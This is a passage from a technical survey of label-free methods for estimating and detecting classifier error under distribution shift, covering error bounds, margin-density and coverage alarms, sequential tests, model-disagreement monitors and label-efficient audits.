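where $W$ is the average distance between matched inputs, $q$ is the share of matched pairs with different labels, and $L$ is the most that any logit can change per unit of distance. Large source margins help in this bound because they permit a larger $\gamma$.

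But a general limit on $L$ is the product of the layers' spectral norms, and this product made the older margin bounds so loose. With three ReLU layers of norm 2, $L$ is at most 8. If $\gamma$ is 4 and $W$ is 0.1, using this limit for $L$ makes the middle term 40 percentage points. With ten such layers, the term is 5,120 percentage points.

Estimating $W$ is also difficult when inputs have many features, because two samples from the same distribution then look far apart. This bias shrinks so slowly that, with 70 features, halving it takes on the order of $10^{21}$ times as much data. Chen and Xia correct for it by splitting each sample in half, measuring the distance between the halves, and removing that distance from the estimate.

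The researchers tested the bound on 180 families of enzymes, predicting the temperature at which a mutated enzyme changes state. They trained a small network on the largest family and used it to predict the temperatures for each of the other 179. On the whole, the bound was slightly above the true average error, which is a good result for a regression task with 20 features. But they computed the label term using labels from every target family. An operator with those labels could measure the error directly. Without them, the operator can compute the distance term but has to assume a value for $q$.

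*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026), a successor paper, extends the applications to coloured digits and to images in different styles. Like its predecessor, it estimates the label term from labelled data on both sides of the shift, so the full bound can still only be used to analyse a shift after the labels have arrived.

### A tighter benchmark from multiaccuracy

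The discrepancy bound adds three quantities: the source error, the discrepancy and the joint error $\lambda$. Stavropoulos shows that a single quantity can replace the source error and the discrepancy. For two classes, the shift multiaccuracy error is

$$\max_f\big[D_T(f)-\mathrm{err}_S(f)\big],$$

and the target error is at most this plus $\lambda$. The proof again uses the classifier $f^*$ that achieves the joint error. The target error is at most $D_T(f^*)+\mathrm{err}_T(f^*)$, and by definition $D_T(f^*)$ exceeds $\mathrm{err}_S(f^*)$ by no more than the maximum.

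Unlike in Dis², a critic now has to match the true source labels rather than the deployed network's predictions. In the earlier example, the network had a source error of 8%, and the critic disagreed with it on 2% of source inputs and 25% of target inputs, so the critic's own source error must be between 6% and 10%. The critic contributes 15 to 19 points to the new maximum, whereas the source error and the critic's discrepancy added up to 31 points. For any fixed set of classifiers, the new maximum is never larger than the sum it replaces. It can be much smaller if the network was trained to keep it low. Stavropoulos gives a procedure for this, but the resulting classifier may have to make some of its predictions at random.

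The maximum depends only on labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, so an operator could approximate it by training critics, but certifying it is much harder. Stavropoulos proves that, even for linear classifiers on $d$ normally distributed features, a broad class of algorithms needs at least $d^{\,\Omega(1/\epsilon)}$ steps to learn a classifier and certify a value of at most $\epsilon$. The joint error $\lambda$ still cannot be estimated from these data. In the example with flipped cat and dog labels, a perfect source classifier has a shift multiaccuracy error of zero, and $\lambda$ accounts for all of its 100% target error.

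## Margin-based alarms on a stream of inputs

An operator who can't be confident in a density ratio, a critic or a joint error can still test whether the predicted margins have changed since deployment. An alarm signals only whether they have changed, whereas an estimate or a bound gives an error rate. With a million inputs, a rise in the low-margin share from 10% to 10.2% is more than six standard errors and would trigger most tests, but accuracy may have barely changed. Even when an alarm correctly detects a harmful change, it doesn't measure the harm, so operators usually respond by obtaining some labels.

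### Margin density

Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, propose a simple alarm of this kind for two-class problems, called margin density drift detection (MD3). It works as follows:

1. Define a margin region around the boundary. For a linear support vector machine (SVM) with score $w\cdot x+b$, the region is $|w\cdot x+b|\le1$. For a classifier that gives probabilities, it contains every input whose two class probabilities differ by at most 0.5. With softmax, this means a predicted margin of at most $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.
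2. Split the initial labelled data into five parts, train on four, and record the share of the fifth that falls in the region. Repeat this for each part. The mean is the reference density, and the standard deviation measures normal variation. Do the same for accuracy.
3. After each new input, update a moving average $d_t=\lambda d_{t-1}+(1-\lambda)s_t$, where $s_t$ is 1 if the input is in the region and 0 otherwise. The constant $\lambda$ is $(N-1)/N$, so a larger $N$ gives a longer memory.
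4. Raise an alarm when $d_t$ is more than two standard deviations from the reference, in either direction.
5. Only then request $N$ labels. If accuracy has fallen by more than two of its own standard deviations, retrain the classifier and compute a new reference. Otherwise, count the alarm as false.

Suppose the reference density is 10%, its standard deviation is 1.5 points and $N$ is 500. The alarm then goes off above 13% or below 7%. If the share of inputs in the region jumps to 20%, the moving average will typically cross 13% after about 180 inputs.

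### Classifiers without an explicit margin

Some classifiers, such as a single decision tree, may output only a label. For these, Sethi and Kantardzic train 20 trees, each on a random half of the features, and measure how much the trees disagree. If each tree casts one vote, an input is in the margin region when the winning class gets at most 15 of the 20 votes.

The random halves matter because the method needs several features that can each predict the class. When one of them changes, the trees that use it start to disagree with those that don't. A classifier that relies on very few features doesn't produce this disagreement. With a logistic regression trained to ignore most features, MD3 raised no alarm on a stream of phishing websites, and accuracy was 86.9%, the same as with no monitoring. MD3 did detect the change with an ensemble of the same kind of classifier, trained on random subsets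 of the features.

### Detections and false alarms

MD3 was tested on six standard datasets, each altered halfway through. When the change scrambled the most informative quarter of the features for one class, the SVM and ensemble versions both detected every change, and each raised one false alarm. When it scrambled the least informative quarter, which barely affected accuracy, neither version raised an alarm. A monitor that directly compared the feature distributions raised 12 alarms.

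The experiments also used four real streams of spam, phishing and network-attack data. The table gives the average accuracy, the average amount of labelling and the total number of false alarms.

| Monitor | Accuracy | False alarms | Inputs labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 0 | 0% |
| MD3, SVM | 90.3% | 2 | 11.2% |
| MD3, ensemble | 90.7% | 2 | 11.2% |
| Feature distributions | 88.3% | 7 | 19.5% |
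| True errors | 91.6% | 0 | 100% |

MD3 performed nearly as well as the fully labelled monitor with about a ninth of the labelling. On the phishing data, it raised one alarm and the labelled monitor raised two, so MD3 probably missed a change.

The same paper's small artificial examples show why margin density cannot serve as an error estimate. These are the changes for the SVM, in percentage points:

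| Shift | Error | Margin density |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs move away from the boundary | 0 | −4 |
| Inputs move towards the boundary | +5 | +42 |
| One feature changes | +19 | +43 |
| Tightly packed classes move | +41 | −72 |
| All features change together | +50 | −5 |

Density rose by almost the same amount when error rose 5 points as when it rose 19 points. In the last case, the inputs moved to the wrong side of the boundary without landing near it, and the ensemble's density did not change. Sethi and Kantardzic consider such drastic changes rare in practice and suggest leaving them to detectors of novel inputs.

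### Alarms from a coverage bound

MD3 has no known false-alarm rate, because its threshold depends on how much five small folds of data vary. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, take their thresholds from a statistical bound. They use coverage, which in selective classification is the share of inputs whose confidence is above a threshold. Their confidence score is one minus the entropy of the network's probabilities.

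For each of ten target coverages, a search over unlabelled source inputs finds a confidence threshold and a lower bound on the coverage at that threshold. With 99% probability, all the bounds calculated during one search hold for the source distribution. The monitor then measures coverage in a window of recent inputs, averages the shortfalls below the ten bounds and uses a t-test to check whether the average differs from zero.

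The theorem assumes only that the source inputs are independent draws from one distribution, but it bounds coverage over that whole distribution, not in each window. In a window of 50 inputs, coverage varies by about seven percentage points when its true value is 50%. If the bound is tight, about half of all unshifted windows would fall below it. The monitor averages only the shortfalls, so chance alone often makes the result positive, and the t-test's nominal false-alarm rate is unreliable. Setting the alarm level using held-out windows of source data would be safer.

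Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested the score on ImageNet with noise, rotation, zoom, deliberately misleading changes and unusual natural images. With a ResNet50 and windows of 50 inputs, the score's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks shifted windows above unshifted ones, was 95%, compared with 87% for the best alternatives. On images of unfamiliar objects, coverage was normal at the 90% level and fell furthest short at around the 40% level, so a monitor that counted only the least confident tenth of inputs would have missed this shift.

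These alarms track confidence, not error. A harmless darkening of the images could set them off, but a shift that makes the network more confident would not, because the monitor ignores coverage above the bounds.

### Repeated checking

Suppose an alarm has a 5% chance of going off on a day when nothing has changed. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. Continuous monitoring has the same problem. In the MD3 example, the moving average has a standard deviation of about 0.95 points when nothing changes, so the alarm levels are more than three standard deviations away. Even so, the average will typically cross one of them by chance within some tens of thousands of inputs.

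An operator could divide the 5% error probability among the planned checks, but this requires knowing the number of checks in advance and makes each one less sensitive. A confidence sequence doesn't require that number. It gives an interval after every input, and with 95% probability all the intervals contain the true value, so the operator can check at any time and stop whenever the result seems clear.

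Shihab and Habib (2026), in *The Cost of Adaptivity*, measured how often an interval contains the true value without this correction. They built the interval for a single check planned in advance, then let an analyst choose the worst-looking moment after seeing the data. The interval contained the true value only 30% of the time with one metric, and never when the analyst could also choose among ten or more metrics.

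Protection against this is fairly cheap. For $M$ independent, normally distributed metrics and up to $T$ observations, they prove that the squared width of the intervals, relative to that of a single planned check, must grow in proportion to

$$\ln(eM)+\ln\ln(e^eT).$$

If we ignore constants, monitoring one metric for a million observations instead of a thousand widens the intervals by about 8%. Monitoring ten metrics instead of one for a thousand observations widens them by about 31%.

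### A sequential test for harmful shift

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, use a confidence sequence to look for a rise in error rather than any change in the inputs. They train a second model to predict where the deployed model will have large errors, and flag an input when the second model's output exceeds a cutoff chosen using labelled source data. For classification, a low predicted margin could serve as the flag instead.

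Since every flagged input is either right or wrong,

$$\mathrm{err}_T\;\ge\;P_T[\text{flagged}]-P_T[\text{flagged and right}].$$

The operator can count the flagged inputs but, without labels, can't tell how many of them the classifier got right. The test therefore assumes that the share of all inputs that are flagged but correctly classified, averaged since deployment, is never higher than on the source data. The test raises an alarm when the resulting lower limit on error exceeds an upper limit on the source error, plus any tolerance the operator allows. Under this assumption, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level chosen in advance, such as 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

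Suppose the network misclassifies 12% of source inputs. The second model flags 10% of source inputs, of which 8 percentage points are misclassified and 2 are classified correctly. If it flags 20% of the new inputs, and we assume that correctly classified inputs still make up at most 2 points, the error is at least 18%, before allowing for sampling error. But if the network classifies all the additional flagged inputs correctly, the error is still 12% and the alarm is false. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of the assumption in their experiments, but an operator cannot check it without labels.

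Averaging over all inputs since deployment also makes the test slow to detect late changes. After 100,000 normal inputs, a ten-point rise in error would have to last 25,000 more inputs to raise the average by two points.

For their main experiments, the researchers used a more sensitive version of the test. It compares the lower limit with the share of source inputs that are flagged and wrong (8% in the example) instead of the total source error (12%). Its guarantee therefore covers only a rise in flagged errors. On more than 7,000 artificial shifts in four tabular datasets, this version detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler test that tracks the average predicted error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The researchers also trained models on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and applied each model to other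 states and years. In this experiment, 1.9% of their test's alarms were false, but it missed 52% of the harmful shifts.

An earlier test by Podkopaev and Ramdas gives the same kind of guarantee when labels arrive promptly, and it assumes nothing about the type of shift. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) presents a method that needs no labels but assumes that only the class frequencies change.

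### D3M and disagreement between models

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a monitor that uses disagreement between models, as Dis² does, but does not train a critic after deployment. The network's last layer outputs a distribution over logits instead of fixed values. The monitor draws many sets of logits for a batch, randomly samples labels from each set, and measures how often these labels differ from the network's predictions. It keeps the highest disagreement rate. Repeating this on batches of held-out source data gives a set of reference rates, and the monitor raises an alarm when a new batch's rate exceeds, for example, their 90th percentile.

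The disagreement rate depends closely on margins. In a two-class problem with temperature 1, if the logits did not vary between draws, a sampled label would differ from the prediction with probability $1/(1+e^{\hat m})$. The expected disagreement rate would then equal one minus the average confidence, which is 9.3% for the batch in the first section under either labelling. D3M can therefore miss confident errors if the logits vary little between draws.

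If the distribution has not changed, the false-alarm rate per check is approximately the chosen level, which was 10% in most of the experiments. The analysis for shifted data covers an idealised two-class version of the method, which searches all classifiers with low source error for the one that disagrees most. With enough data, this version's false-alarm rate stays close to the chosen level if none of these classifiers disagrees more on the target than on the source.

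Linking disagreement to error requires more assumptions. If each input's correct label is unchanged and the true labelling is among the classifiers considered, a rise in error implies that some accurate classifier disagrees more on the target. The paper's argument for the converse requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the limit on the size of the shift, plus an allowance for source error. But a shift that moves 5% of the probability can raise disagreement between two fixed classifiers by at most five points, and the condition requires at least ten. No real shift can meet it, so the argument does not show that greater disagreement means greater error.

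D3M performs better in practice than this theory suggests, though its results are uneven. With batches of 50, it detected 99% of harmful shifts on tumour slides from different hospitals, 74% on a re-collected version of CIFAR-10 and 69% on heart-disease records. The detection rate on the heart-disease records had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across training runs. Detectron, an earlier method that needs the training data and further training after deployment, detected 96%, 83% and 82% on the same three datasets. On hospital records whose distribution changed over time with little loss of accuracy, D3M raised few false alarms.

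### A monitor that ranked the years by error

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) describes a monitor whose alarm can follow a decline in accuracy without measuring it. The monitor combines three label-free signals into a "competence" score: how easily a classifier can tell new inputs from old ones, how much the features behind the predictions have changed, and how uncertain the predictions are.

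One test used a model that predicted from the text of 36,642 Reddit posts about climate topics whether each post would get high or low engagement. The model's error rose from 15% in 2019 to 35% in 2023. The monitor's rank correlation with the yearly error was 0.90, which means it ordered the five years correctly except for one swap between neighbours in the ranking. Only 5 of the 120 possible orders do at least as well, so the result is unlikely to be chance, but five years is a small sample. On Telegram messages, the correlation was 0.60.

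The score is a weighted sum of the three signals, with fixed weights and a common scale, so it is not an error rate. The rank correlation depends only on the order of the years, so it would be the same if the score had risen by 0.001 a year while the error more than doubled. An operator who saw the score rise would have a reason to request labels, but could not tell how much the error had grown.

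The score was also moderately useful for deciding which predictions to withhold. When the model answered only the 70% of Reddit posts with the lowest estimated risk, its error fell from 32% to 27%, which implies an error of about 44% on the withheld posts.

Another experiment by Shakhovska and colleagues shows the danger of relying on confidence alone. They combined a model that used the Reddit text with one that used information about the author and community, then corrupted the text. Weighting the two models by confidence gave an error of 45%, no better than a plain average, because the text model's confidence stayed high. Weights that also accounted for changes in the inputs reduced the error to 31%.

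### Small labelled audits

A random sample of labelled target inputs avoids these assumptions about shift. To estimate accuracy to within five points with 95% confidence, an operator needs at most

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times0.25}{0.05^2}\approx385$$

labels. The 0.25 is the largest possible variance of a right-or-wrong outcome, reached at 50% accuracy. If the error is about 10%, roughly 139 labels are enough.

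The operator can use margins to reduce the number of labels needed. Under labelling A in the first section, 1.4% of predictions with a margin of 4 are wrong, compared with 30% of those with a margin of 1. If the operator samples the two groups separately, in proportion to their size, about 112 labels give the same precision as 139 random ones. If the operator roughly knows the error rates and takes 62% of the sample from the low-margin group, about 75 labels are enough.

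If those guesses are wrong, the estimate remains unbiased as long as the operator weights each group by its true share of the inputs, but it may become less precise. Under labelling B, where confident errors are common, the same 62% allocation would require about 515 labels, compared with 369 for plain random sampling. Proportional sampling would require about 363 and is safer after an unknown shift.

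Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine grouping with more frequent sampling of uncertain inputs. They divide the batch into groups by features, predicted class or score, and give each group a number of labels proportional to its size. Within a group, they sample inputs with high estimated risk more often and give each one correspondingly less weight. The table shows efficiency relative to random sampling, so a value of 2 means random sampling would need about twice as many labels.

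| Dataset | Error rate | Labels | Importance sampling alone | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.5% | 50 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 18.9% | 500 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Handwritten digits | 3.8% | 80 | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.8% | 750 | 1.62 | 1.59 |

On MNIST, where the error rate was 1%, 100 labels chosen by the combined method were worth almost 900 random ones, a ratio of 8.97. Removing the differences between groups reduces variance, but fixing each group's share of the labels adds some. The method beats importance sampling alone when the reduction is larger than the addition, which it was not on the digits or CIFAR-10. A shift that produces many confident errors could also hurt the method, because the sample would contain few of these errors and each would carry a large weight.

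An audit of overall accuracy can miss a failing class. For the prediction sets that Han and colleagues study, a guarantee for every class requires enough labels from each one. With ten classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, their audit needs at least 57 labelled examples per class to set a useful threshold. If one class makes up 1% of the inputs, an operator who labels inputs at random would need to label about 5,700 to find 57 examples of it.
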